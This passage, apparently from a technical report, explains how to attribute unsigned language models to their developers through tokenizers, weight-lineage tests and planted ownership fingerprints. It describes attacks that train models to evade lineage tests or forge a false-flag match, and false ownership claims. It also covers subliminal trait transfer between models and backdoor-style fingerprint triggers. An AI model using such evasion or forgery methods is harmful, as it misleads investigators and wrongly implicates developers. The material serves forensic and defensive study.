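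Model size and length of training also seem to matter. Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 tokens in Google's Gemma 2B and 800 in Gemma 7B, though the two share a vocabulary and a developer. That difference is larger than any in the table between a borrower and its original. An examiner therefore shouldn't treat a high count alone as a sign of a borrowed tokenizer.

Which tokens fail is more informative. Models from several developers fail on " ForCanBeConverted", a token in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 vocabulary, but so do GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so this failure doesn't distinguish a borrower from a genuine OpenAI model of that period. " SolidGoldMagikarp" separates the models better, since Land and Bartolo confirmed the failure in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The best test strings for a suspected borrower would be ones that Company A's own models handle and the unsigned model doesn't, ideally with several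 of Company A's models as controls.

This check partly works without access to the weights. Land and Bartolo asked closed models to repeat suspicious strings exactly. Claude 2.1 failed on some strings taken from the published Claude 2 tokenizer, while the Claude 3 models repeated all of them, which fits the change of tokenizer between the two generations. A Mistral model called "medium" failed on strings that typically cause problems for Llama 2, and a leaked early version had already suggested that it descended from Llama 2. The failures are evidence of a Llama vocabulary, but they would look much the same if Mistral had trained a new model from scratch with that vocabulary, so the leak remains the better evidence of descent.

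Repetition tests are valuable to an examiner who distrusts a service's reported token counts, because the results depend on the model. If the counts fit Company A's tokenizer but the model garbles strings that are glitch tokens only in Company B's vocabulary, the mismatch needs explaining. Correct repetition is weaker evidence, because the model may have seen the strings often enough in training, or the developer may have repaired it. *GlitchPatch* (2026) describes a repair that doesn't change the model's weights.

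### Languages and embeddings that do not fit

The examiner can also compare the languages in the vocabulary with the languages the model knows. If a model is excellent in Chinese but its vocabulary was built almost entirely from Portuguese, either its Chinese ability or its vocabulary probably came from somewhere else. Hayase and colleagues' method could estimate how much of each language went into the vocabulary, but neither they nor the researchers who studied tokenizer conversion measured how often such a mismatch correctly identifies a borrowed or converted model.

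Treating a mismatch between a tokenizer's languages and a model's as a sign of a borrowed vocabulary would raise many false alarms. OpenAI reused its GPT-3.5 tokenizer for GPT-4, which handles many languages well, although Hayase and colleagues estimate that only 3.2% of the tokenizer's training text was in languages other than English. They also found almost no Chinese, Arabic or Hindi in the text used to train Llama's first tokenizer. A tokenizer can split unfamiliar scripts into small pieces, so a model can learn a language that its vocabulary covers poorly.

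Embeddings give a sharper test if someone claims a particular parent. Suppose an unsigned model has Company A's vocabulary and is documented as a descendant of A's open weights. Its embeddings of common tokens should resemble A's. If they don't, either the documentation is wrong or later training changed the model a great deal, and comparing the remaining weights can help show which. If the embeddings of the shared tokens match Company B's model instead, somebody probably converted B's model to A's vocabulary. The conversion could be innocent, as with the Portuguese Qwen models, whose developers named the parent.

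Tokens added to a vocabulary can also remain distinguishable from the original ones. Rakuten 7B is a model that was trained further and had its vocabulary extended for Japanese. When Land and Bartolo plotted measures taken from its embeddings, the added tokens formed a separate cluster. An examiner could use such a cluster to work out which part of a vocabulary was added later, but not who added it.

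### Tokenizers that nobody has published

AI services charge by the token, so companies often publish their tokenizers to let customers check what they are paying for. Anthropic published one for Claude 2 but not for Claude 3. In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, Rando and Tramèr partly reconstructed the missing one by asking Claude to repeat text and watching the tokens arrive over the network one at a time. They label the result unofficial.

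A reconstruction of this kind shows only how Claude splits the strings that somebody has tried. It doesn't supply the merge list, and it can easily miss rare tokens because nobody knows which strings to try. Token counts reveal even less than the stream, since two tokenizers can split a word in different places and still produce the same number of pieces. Developers can also change their tokenizers. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4.7 has an updated tokenizer, which can turn the same text into up to 1.35 times as many tokens. Even a careful copy of the earlier tokenizer would not match the newest model's.

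A close match to an unpublished tokenizer is therefore stronger evidence than a match to a published one, especially if it extends to rare strings that outsiders have had no reason to test. It still doesn't prove that Company A made the model, because another developer could have obtained the tokenizer through a leak, a theft or a former employee. The examiner would also need Company A's help with the test, even though the company has a stake in the result.

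If Company A's tokenizer is published, a match to it is about as likely if Company A made the model as if someone wanted Company A blamed, so the likelihood ratio between those explanations is close to 1. A behavioural fingerprint that also points to Company A adds little, because Chang and colleagues list shared tokenizers among the things that can make models behave alike. The two matches may partly be the same evidence counted twice.

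A mismatch can be far more informative than a match, as it was with the Rich header in Olympic Destroyer. A service might report Company A's token counts while its model garbles Company B's glitch tokens, or a supposedly new model might contain thousands of embeddings copied from an older one. The examiner would first have to rule out a declared conversion, a change of tokenizer version and an intermediary that recalculates the counts. If none of these explains it, the mismatch is good evidence that somebody has misrepresented the model, but identifying who did it will take other evidence.

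## Experiments on weights: can descent be faked or hidden?

Unlike a tokenizer, which anyone can reuse, a model's weights come from one particular training run. If the weights of an unsigned model leak, an examiner who also has Company A's weights can check whether one set descends from the other. Researchers have measured how well such checks still work after a model is changed, and one group has also tried to forge a match.

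### Random starting points

Before training, a developer sets a new model's weights to random numbers. Training then adjusts them in small steps to reduce the model's errors. Two developers who use the same design, and even the same training text, will start from different random numbers and finish with different weights. This is because many sets of weights do the same job equally well, and nothing in training favours one particular set.

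The simplest way to compare two lists of weights is cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two lists of $n$ random numbers centred on zero, the similarity is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. One attention matrix in a model with 7 billion weights may have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so two random matrices of that size would typically have a similarity of about 0.0002.

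A descendant starts from its parent's weights instead of random numbers. If further training moves the weights by a fraction $r$ of their total length, in a direction unrelated to the weights themselves, the similarity to the parent is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

which is still 0.995 when $r$ is a tenth. Real models behave much like this. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured a similarity of 0.9986 between Meta's Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chatbot whose developers trained Llama 2 on another 370 million tokens. The average between unrelated models was 0.034.

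Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, build a test on the same idea. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to the random weights from which the parent began:

$$\theta_{\text{change}} = \theta_{\text{start}} + \theta_{\text{parent}} - \theta_{\text{child}}$$

The resulting model should contain whatever the child lost or altered, so its knowledge and the child's should add up to the parent's. Shang and colleagues present this as a necessary condition for descent, so a model could pass without being a descendant. The test also requires the parent's starting weights, which normally only the parent's developer has.

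### What reordering changes

Comparing weights number by number can fail because the same model can be written down in many ways. Similarly, a spreadsheet with reordered columns and updated formulas looks different but calculates the same results.

In a language model, the attention layers use a "query" matrix $W_Q$ and a "key" matrix $W_K$ to decide how much each word should draw on the others. Only the product of the two matters for that decision. A tiny example is

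$$W_Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\-1&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_QW_K^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\3&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Now suppose that someone multiplies the first column of $W_Q$ by 10, divides the first column of $W_K$ by 10, and swaps the two rows of both matrices:

$$W_Q'=\begin{pmatrix}-10&5\\20&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_K'=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0.2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_Q'W_K'^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}5&3\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

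Matching swaps elsewhere keep the whole model's answers the same. But the cosine similarity between the old and new query matrices is −0.32, so an examiner who relied on it would call the models unrelated.

The product still contains the same four numbers, in different places. Its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along its main perpendicular directions, are 6.32 and 3.16 both before and after. Its eigenvalues, the stretching factors along directions that the matrix leaves unchanged, are 5 and 4 both times. In general, if $P$ is a reordering and $C$ is any reversible rescaling or mixing of columns, then

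$$(PW_QC)(PW_KC^{-T})^{T} = P\,(W_QW_K^{T})\,P^{T}$$

The column changes cancel out, and the reordering only relabels the directions.

*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) turns these unchanging quantities into a lineage test. For each of the first eight layers, the test takes the 256 largest singular values and the 256 largest eigenvalues, and scales each list to the same length. It computes the eigenvalues from $W_Q^{T}W_K$, a smaller product with the same non-zero eigenvalues. It then adds up the absolute differences between two models' lists, and a total below 24 counts as evidence of descent.

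Zhang and colleagues reordered the weights of OPT-1.3B, an open-weight model from Meta. This changed its query weights by a total of 2.7 million but its fingerprint by only 0.0049. Rescaling and mixing the columns of eight layers changed the fingerprint by 0.0259. Tang and colleagues saw the same contrast on Llama 3.1. After one kind of reordering, plain cosine similarity fell to 0.04, while the score from an older method built on similar invariants stayed at 1.

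Further training does change the singular values, but by a limited amount. A result called Weyl's inequality guarantees that no singular value moves by more than the size of the change to the matrix:

$$|\sigma_i(M+\Delta M)-\sigma_i(M)| \le \|\Delta M\|$$

Eigenvalues have no such firm guarantee and can be more sensitive, so for those the evidence comes mainly from experiments.

### Further training, pruning and merging

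Two newer programs run the model on test texts and record what happens inside it. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 60 pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as a claim that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. It measures how the changed word in each pair redirects the model's attention, then checks whether two models' attention shifts in a similar pattern across the 60 pairs.

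Tang and colleagues' program, TrFP, measures how each layer of a model changes the long list of numbers that represents a text. It records the size of the change relative to the list, how that size differs from the previous layer's, and how much the list has changed since the start. All three are lengths or differences between lengths, so reordering the numbers does not affect them. Two models count as a match if their similarity is at least 0.5.

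Each group reported these results for its own program:

| Model compared with its parent | SELF distance (lower is closer) | AttnDiff similarity | TrFP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna: Llama 2 plus 370 million tokens of training | 0.9 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llemma: Llama 2 plus 700 billion tokens | 12.7 | 0.986 | 1.000 |
| Llama 2 cut from 7 to 1.3 billion weights | 23.3 | 0.988 | 0.884 |
| EvoLLM-JP: a merge, compared with three parents | 2.1–2.2 | 0.956–1.000 | 0.800–0.810 |

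Ordinary reworking therefore rarely hides descent. Llemma's developers trained it on hundreds of billions of tokens of mathematics and code, and all three programs still connect it to Llama 2. The hardest case for SELF is pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller. The pruned Llama 2 comes in under the threshold of 24 by less than one point, and a threshold of 22 would have missed it. That success may come partly from how the threshold was set, because Zhang and colleagues picked 24 after seeing that it worked best on their benchmark.

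On that benchmark of 65 models from seven lineages, SELF detected 97.9% of descendants at a setting that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs. A match was therefore about 98 times as likely for a descendant as for an unrelated model. SELF's main failure was on a merged model that contained only a small proportion of its ancestor's weights.

Published figures for older methods are less consistent. *SELF* repeats an earlier paper's value of 0.025 for the cosine similarity between Llama 2 and WizardMath, a model trained further on mathematics, while Tang and colleagues measured 0.9996. The groups may have used different code or different versions of WizardMath. An examiner who relied on the 0.025 figure would miss WizardMath's obvious descent from Llama 2.

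### False matches between unrelated models

An innocent developer cares more about whether a program rejects unrelated models. In SELF's tests, the unrelated model closest to Llama 2 was Mistral 7B, at a distance of 34.5, which is reasonably far above the threshold.

Published results for AttnDiff conflict. Its paper reports similarities below 0.22 for unrelated models. But in the paper's wider test, on 36 descendants of Llama 2 and 33 unrelated models, the precision figure implies that a threshold of 0.25 caught every descendant but wrongly flagged 8 unrelated models. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but missed 8 descendants. When Tang and colleagues tested AttnDiff on other models, unrelated pairs scored 0.75 on average, and at their threshold of 0.5 it correctly cleared only 192 of 672 unrelated pairs. They were promoting a competing program and wrote their own sentence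 pairs, so the test may not have shown AttnDiff at its best. Even so, the results show that an examiner can't assume a threshold that works for one set of models and test sentences will work for another.

Part of the trouble lies in the score that AttnDiff uses, centred kernel alignment or CKA. It compares two tables, each showing how similar a model's internal responses to the various test texts are. With few texts and many measurements per text, each response resembles itself far more than it resembles the others. That happens in both models, and this trivial agreement dominates the score. For two sets of pure random numbers, with $n$ texts and $d$ measurements each, CKA is roughly

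$$\frac{d}{d+n}$$

With 200 texts and 8,192 measurements, the formula gives 0.976, and Tang and colleagues measured the same value. A corrected version of the score lowered the value to 0.001.

The correction did not make every comparison of internal responses reliable. Tang and colleagues applied it to seven models with no common descent, and the pairs still had an average similarity of 0.69. When they filled the same seven designs with random weights, the average was 0.46. Training therefore makes the internal responses of unrelated models more alike, presumably because the models learn from similar text. One Qwen3 model scored slightly higher with a Qwen2.5 model than with its own chat version. Similar internal responses are poor evidence of descent, because models whose weights have nothing in common can produce them.

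On these models, TrFP matched all 98 related pairs and rejected all 672 unrelated ones, with average scores of 0.89 and 0.25 respectively. The 672 rejections are weaker evidence than 672 independent successes would be, because the models came from only seven families, which can form 21 different pairs of families. Nobody outside the group that built TrFP appears to have repeated the test.

### Attempts to escape or forge a match

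Each group also attacked its own program. Tang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of how TrFP works but kept the examiner's test texts secret. The attacker chose its own texts and trained two models to stop matching their parents on them. The similarity fell almost to −1, the opposite of a match, on those texts but stayed above 0.5 on the secret ones throughout 1,000 training steps. Stronger attacks mostly just made the models worse.

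The AttnDiff experiment had a similar result on a pair of Gemma 2 models. An attacker who knew 12 of the 60 sentence pairs lowered the similarity on those 12 from 0.992 to 0.738, but the similarity on 60 new pairs stayed at about 0.99. The attack lasted only 96 training steps, and the paper says the result doesn't establish robustness against unlimited effort. Both experiments suggest that an examiner should keep the test texts private and replace any that leak.

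These attackers were trying to hide a model's descent. Only Zhang and colleagues' experiments with SELF include a direct attempt at a false flag, in which they trained Llama 2 to produce the fingerprint of Qwen 2.5. The distance between the two models started at 57.4 and had to fall below 24 for the attack to succeed, but it fell only to about 52.7. The altered model was still only 6.1 from the original Llama 2, and it had become useless. Its perplexity on a standard text collection, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose as high as 4,071, and Zhang and colleagues consider anything above 60 unacceptable.

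This result suggests that making unrelated models look related is difficult, even for someone who has both sets of weights and knows exactly what the examiner will measure. That is encouraging for an examiner, but the result covers only one pair of models and one attack method.

### Qwen's traces in Nvidia's models

The comparisons so far were between a model and its known parent, but an examiner often has only a list of possible relatives. Chang and colleagues studied that situation using Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose starting weights Nvidia has documented.

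They used two programs that measure different things. Cisco's combines five signals from the weights, and they used it to find the 15 nearest neighbours of each Nemotron model in a catalogue of 184. VAIL's program feeds fixed text into a model, approximates the model's response with a simpler linear one, and uses the sizes of that approximation's eigenvalues. It found the 100 nearest neighbours in a catalogue of 1,159 models. The researchers then counted how many of the neighbours were Qwen models:

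| Starting weights | Nemotron models in Cisco's test | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Nemotron models in VAIL's test | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 27 | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 9 | 11.9% | 10 | 20.4% |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 9 | 3.9% |

Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue and 14.9% of VAIL's. In Cisco's test, the Nemotron models built on Qwen had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected from Qwen's share of the catalogue (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.02). In VAIL's test, they had 1.89 times as many (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.24).

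Chang and colleagues also shuffled the group labels 100,000 times in each catalogue to see how often chance would produce such a clear ordering of the three groups. Judging by the probabilities they report, no shuffle did so in Cisco's data and one did in VAIL's. They also checked families with no documented Qwen weights. In VAIL's catalogue, Google's models had exactly the expected share of Qwen neighbours, and Meta's had far fewer than expected. Cisco explains that these comparisons can't rule out coincidence, but they do show that the pattern didn't arise just because the catalogues contain so many Qwen models.

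So further training and a new brand name did not hide the group's ancestry, but that doesn't make either program a reliable test of a single model. Among the Nemotron models built on Qwen, the share of Qwen neighbours in VAIL's test ranged from 0 to 54%, with a median of 25%. Among those built on Nvidia's own weights, it reached 38%. An examiner who found a share of 30% could not tell which weights the model was built on.

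Chang and colleagues say that the results agree with Nvidia's documentation but don't independently show how the models were trained. Shared designs, tokenizers, training text or teacher models could also create similarities. Nvidia's use of text generated by Qwen might explain why its models looked somewhat like Qwen's in VAIL's test but not in Cisco's, although the study couldn't separate that effect from differences between the programs and catalogues. Several of the models are close variants of one another, so the real uncertainty may be larger than the intervals suggest. The results also don't show where the training data came from or who controls a deployed model.

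### Two accusations from weight statistics

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, an anonymous account called HonestAGI accused the company of building it on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. According to zhangxinyue (2025), the accuser claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

HonestAGI's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025), reduces each attention matrix to its standard deviation, which measures how widely its weights are spread. It plots that number layer by layer and calculates the correlation between two models' curves, which was 0.927 for Pangu and Qwen.

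The correlation of 0.927 is less telling than it sounds, because the method discards nearly everything that makes weights distinctive. If the spread grows with depth in two unrelated models, their curves will agree. Suppose the values are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in one model and 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 in the other. The correlation is 0.99, even if neither model descends from the other. Interpreting 0.927 therefore requires knowing how often unrelated models reach it. The paper had few independent models for estimating this, since nine of the 13 it examined besides Pangu were Alibaba's own.

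The accuser also pointed to a copyright notice naming "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code. The notice was good evidence that Huawei had reused some of Alibaba's code. According to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei said it had referred to other open-source code under the relevant standards. But the code that runs a model is separate from the model's weights, so reusing Alibaba's code did not mean that Huawei had used Alibaba's weights, just as 01.AI's use of Llama's design did not mean that it had used Llama's weights.

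Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes the company's statement that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". Huawei said it had trained the model on its own Ascend chips. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy. Alibaba, Qwen's developer, owns the South China Morning Post, which covered the dispute in *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*.

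Neither the published correlation nor a company's denial establishes whether Huawei used Qwen's weights. Both models were available to download, so an examiner could have tested this much better by comparing their attention matrices, either directly or with a method such as SELF, and by including many unrelated models as controls.

A South Korean dispute had a clearer ending. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, the head of Sionic AI, alleged that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage was taking part in a government programme to develop Korean models from scratch, so the allegation was serious. The main evidence was a very high cosine similarity between the models' layer-normalisation weights, which control the scale of the numbers passing through each layer.

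Those weights are an exception to the rule about random starting points. Developers usually set them all to 1, and training often leaves them positive and fairly close together. Two independent models might have

$$a=(1.1,\ 0.9,\ 1.1,\ 0.9),\qquad b=(1.1,\ 1.1,\ 0.9,\ 0.9)$$

The cosine similarity between these lists is 0.99, but subtracting the average of 1 from every number reduces it to exactly 0. Almost all of the resemblance came from the common starting value, and none from what the models had learned. Upstage's defenders made essentially this objection and pointed out that unrelated models also scored highly.

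As well as using statistics, Upstage presented training logs and intermediate versions of the model at a public session that its chief executive, Sung Kim, held in Seoul on 2 January. Ko apologised the next day. The records could show whether Upstage's model had developed from a random start, which the disputed similarity could not. Huawei could have answered its accuser in the same way.

### When real descent points to the wrong developer

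If the unsigned model's weights match Company A's, the match's value as evidence depends mostly on whether outsiders could already get Company A's weights.

If Company A has always kept its weights private, an examiner needs its help to show that another model is closely related to Company A's. Without that help, the examiner has to rely on prose, token counts and other outward signs. If Company A allows a comparison and the weights match closely, the suspects narrow to Company A, any partner that had access, and anyone who stole the weights. A forger without the weights can't build on them, and the SELF experiment suggests that imitating them would be hard even with a copy to use as a target.

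Now suppose that Company A publishes its weights. The comparison becomes easy, and nearly worthless for naming the developer. Anyone can download the model, train it further and release the result. If $A$ stands for Company A and $F$ for a forger who started from Company A's published weights, then

$$\frac{P(\text{match}\mid A\text{ built on its own weights})}{P(\text{match}\mid F\text{ built on them})}\approx 1$$

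SELF's likelihood ratio of 98 compares descent with coincidence. It doesn't help choose between the two explanations here, because the descent is real in both.

In this kind of false flag, the forger starts from a model that examiners will recognise and doesn't need to forge any weights. Better lineage tests make the problem worse, because they give stronger evidence for the misleading clue, even after more retraining.

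Weights and prose can point to different developers even when no one intends to deceive. DeepSeek trained models from the Qwen and Llama families on answers from its own R1 and published the resulting students. SELF measured distances of 3.4 to 4.8 between three of these students and the models they started from, well inside the threshold. Their weights therefore point to Alibaba or Meta, while programs that trace a teacher's prose point to DeepSeek. The prose happens to identify the right developer here because DeepSeek made both the teacher and the students. If an unknown developer had trained the same students, neither the weights nor the prose would have identified it.

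The examiner can learn more by subtracting the parent's weights and studying the remainder, which is the work of whoever modified the model afterwards. In the Rio case, the remainder matched changes Nex-AGI had made, which exposed a second parent. If the remainder matches nothing known, the examiner can conclude only that somebody did further work.

Finding out which version of Company A's model is the parent may also help. Companies save many intermediate versions during training and usually publish only a few. If an unsigned model is closer to an unpublished version than to any published one, a stranger who had only the public files can't have made it. Company A would have to give access to its unpublished versions for this test, and none of these studies has tried it.

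### What shared starting weights pass on

If an unsigned model has Company A's weights and also behaves like Company A's models, *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives examiners a reason to be cautious about counting these as two separate pieces of evidence.

Researchers instructed a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on what remained. Before this training, the copy named owls as its favourite animal about 12% of the time. Afterwards it did so more than 60% of the time, although the word "owl" never appeared in the new training data. The effect generally disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

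The mathematics explains why a shared starting point matters. Let the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that gave the teacher its new trait. Let $J$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to imitate those outputs, its weights change by

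$$\Delta_S=\eta J^{T}J\Delta_T$$

The overlap between the two changes is

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ge 0$$

In a single small training step, the student's weights therefore never move against the teacher's change, and they move partly along it whenever the teacher's outputs have changed at all. This holds whatever the training text is about. If the two models started from different weights, the same change has a different effect in each, and the argument no longer applies. The argument also doesn't cover longer training, for which the evidence is experimental.

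OLMo and Qwen did not start from Claude's weights, so the earlier experiment in which they began to call themselves Claude probably worked differently, through recognisable features of Claude's prose.

Cloud and colleagues' result means that a model built on Company A's open weights could pick up habits from text written by Company A's other models more easily than an unrelated model would. This could help a forger, but it could also affect an innocent developer who trained on some of that text after filtering out every mention of Company A. In either case, the shared weights partly explain the similar behaviour, so the similarity adds less to the case against Company A than it seems to.

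## Ownership proofs and training records: what only the real developer can show

Training leaves traces in a model by accident, but a developer can also create evidence of ownership deliberately, by planting a secret mark in the model or keeping records of how it trained the weights. This evidence should be hard for outsiders to fake because it depends on information that only the developer has. But researchers designed most ownership tests to catch thieves who deny copying a model, and gave much less thought to people who falsely accuse others of copying.

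### Accusers who choose the questions

An ownership test usually involves an accuser, a suspect and a judge. The accuser gives the judge some test inputs and the unusual answers that its own model supposedly gives to them. The judge runs the inputs through the suspect's model and upholds the claim if the share of matching answers exceeds a threshold. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined 16 such tests, most built for image classifiers (models that label pictures), and found that all of them work roughly this way.

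This kind of proof can be abused because the accuser picks the inputs. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and a picture that fools one classifier often fools unrelated ones too. A dishonest accuser can therefore register pictures that nearly every classifier gets wrong, and later present the shared mistakes as proof of copying.

Liu and colleagues tried false claims against six of the tests. One target was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises features of faces. The researchers knew nothing about how Amazon had built it, and their own model was unrelated to it.

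| What the test looks for | Highest threshold considered | Score of Amazon's model |
|---|---|---|
| Planted wrong answers to unrelated pictures | 59.0 | 68.4 |
| Planted answers entangled with the model's normal task | 3.7 | 68.0 |
| Planted answers hidden in ordinary-looking pictures | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| Altered replies that the owner sent to customers | 45.0 | 68.0 |
| A fingerprint made of pictures the model gets wrong | 36.0 | 68.4 |
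| Signs of the owner's training data | 20.0 | 99.9 |

The scores are percentages of matching answers, except in the last row, which is a statistical measure on a similar scale. Amazon's model scored 0 on that measure before the manipulation. Afterward, all six tests would have wrongly identified it as a copy.

On two other collections of pictures, false claims also passed all six tests at a moderate threshold. Liu and colleagues report that at the strictest threshold, only the test with ordinary-looking pictures rejected them, though their results show that the altered-replies test also did so in one set-up, at 69.3% against a threshold of 76%. The test with ordinary-looking pictures rejected false claims because it required 100% agreement, so a real thief could escape such a test by changing a single answer.

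The accuser does not need a good model. At the moderate threshold, one that labelled 75% of pictures correctly was enough to claim ownership of a model that labelled 86.3% correctly. But the accuser's training data must be similar to the suspect's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer.

These experiments don't show how easily an accuser could do the same with language models, but language-model tests can go wrong even when everyone is honest. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) compares four such tests on an Italian adaptation of Llama 3, which is a true derivative, and on unrelated models. On every test, at least one unrelated model scored higher than the Italian one. On the paper's own test, the Italian model scored 0.30 and four unrelated models scored 0.35.

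Someone could also misuse such a test to make examiners blame Company A for an unsigned model. They could send the examiners questions that supposedly identify Company A's models but that most models answer alike. The unsigned model would then match, whoever made it.

### Limiting the accuser's choices

As a simple precaution, the judge can try the accuser's inputs on several control models that are certainly unrelated to the case. If these models also count as copies, the judge should throw out the claim. Liu and colleagues suggest this, but warn that an accuser who can query the control models could tailor the inputs so that those models don't count as copies. Keeping the control models private would make that harder. The judge could also generate the inputs, which works for some tests but not for those that depend on the owner's training data or on replies to real customers.

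Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, restrict the accuser in a different way, by fixing the result in advance. The developer chooses a target, such as a tiny black-and-white drawing of 256 dots. It then adjusts the test pictures until a fixed rule turns its model's responses to them into that drawing, and registers the target, the pictures and the model with a trusted third party, which records the date. A suspect's model counts as a copy if it reproduces the drawing with at most 80 wrong dots. If an unrelated model's responses were effectively coin tosses, the chance of that would be

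$$\sum_{d=0}^{80}\binom{256}{d}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{256}\approx 10^{-9}$$

Making unrelated models all produce one particular drawing is much harder than making them agree on something. In the experiments, FIT-Print recognised all 48 copied or reworked models and made no false matches in 144 comparisons with independent models. Five older tests that only query the model wrongly matched between 4.0% and 39.6% of the independent models.

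The 144 comparisons reuse the same 48 models, which come from four originals, so they are weaker evidence than 144 separate successes. The one-in-a-billion figure also doesn't apply to a cheat, who would choose pictures that make the responses far from random. Shao and colleagues tested this case by optimising the pictures on independent models, and the number of wrong dots on other independent models hardly changed. This is encouraging, but the main experiments again used image classifiers.

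SELF, the lineage test based on a model's attention weights, uses no test inputs. Zhang and colleagues argue that it inherently resists false claims because the accuser has no inputs to choose. However, it works only if the judge has the suspect's weights.

### How a commitment works

If the examiner can only query the model, the owner can still limit its own freedom to cheat by making a commitment. In an invented example, it would work like this:

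1. Before releasing its model, Company A makes up a question that nobody would ask by chance, "How many spoons does the lighthouse owe?", and trains the model to reply "Without a doubt".
2. Company A puts the question, the answer, its own name and a long random number into a file, and runs the file through a hash function. This is a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file changes the whole string, and there is no practical way to recover the file from the string or to find a different file that gives the same string.
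3. Company A publishes the string somewhere that records the date, and keeps the file secret.
4. An unsigned model appears a year later. Company A gives the file to an examiner, who runs it through the same hash function and gets the published string. The examiner now knows that Company A had fixed the question and answer by the recorded date.
5. The examiner puts the question to the unsigned model.

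The random number stops outsiders from discovering the secret by hashing likely questions until one matches. Without the date, an accuser could query the finished model, pick out a few of its strangest answers and claim to have planted them. Liu and colleagues note that most ownership tests don't explicitly require a date, and say they knew of no model with a dated commitment.

A commitment cannot prove that the secret was chosen fairly. Liu and colleagues designed their false claims to work even if the accuser had to commit to its pictures before the suspect's model existed. Pictures that fool most existing classifiers will probably fool future ones too.

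### Letting the hash pick the answers

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) describes a method that stops a model's owner from choosing the answer to each fingerprint question. The owner writes a list of questions and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" or "That's correct", then hashes each question together with both full lists. The last part of each hash, a number from 0 to 255, selects the answer to that question. Changing any question changes every hash, so the owner can't adjust one answer without disturbing the rest. The owner then trains the model to give the selected answers.

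If an unrelated model picked evenly and independently among the 256 answers, its chance of getting all $k$ questions right would be

$$\left(\frac{1}{256}\right)^k$$

This is 1 in 65,536 for two questions, about 1 in 17 million for three, and about 1 in $10^{24}$ for ten.

The actual rule is more lenient. Russinovich and colleagues ask ten questions and accept two correct answers, because later training may have damaged some of the marks. If $q$ is the chance of one accidental match, the chance of a false alarm is

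$$1-(1-q)^{10}-10q(1-q)^9$$

A real model can reply with anything, not just the listed answers, and Russinovich and colleagues found that $q$ was below 1 in 1,000 for unmarked models. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 1 in 22,000, compared with about 1 in 1,500 if $q$ were 1 in 256.

These odds apply to a single list of questions. An accuser who prepared a thousand lists and revealed only the most successful one would have about a 4% chance of a false match at the lower value of $q$, and about 49% at the higher one. An examiner should therefore find out how many lists the accuser committed to, or require more correct answers. Five out of ten would happen by chance less than once in a billion tries, even at the higher value.

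The marks are reasonably durable. After further training, including on medical conversations, the examiner would usually need at most a few dozen attempts to be 99% sure of getting two different correct answers, although one set-up needed 270. When another AI model reworded every reply, only two of the ten marks remained, just enough to support a claim.

A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a matching one. A hidden instruction to talk like a pirate suppressed the marks, unless the owner had trained the model to give the secret answers despite such instructions. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, note that many methods overlook what a thief can do while running the model, such as altering its replies so they no longer match exactly. Company A also can't clear itself by showing that its mark is absent, because it could have released an unmarked model.

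### What a mark proves

A planted mark connects a model with its owner's weights or outputs, but someone else may have released the model. If Company A publishes marked weights, a forger who builds on them gets the mark too, without knowing it exists. A thief who steals the weights also gets the mark. In both cases, Company A can honestly open its commitment and pass the examiner's test, which strengthens the case against it.

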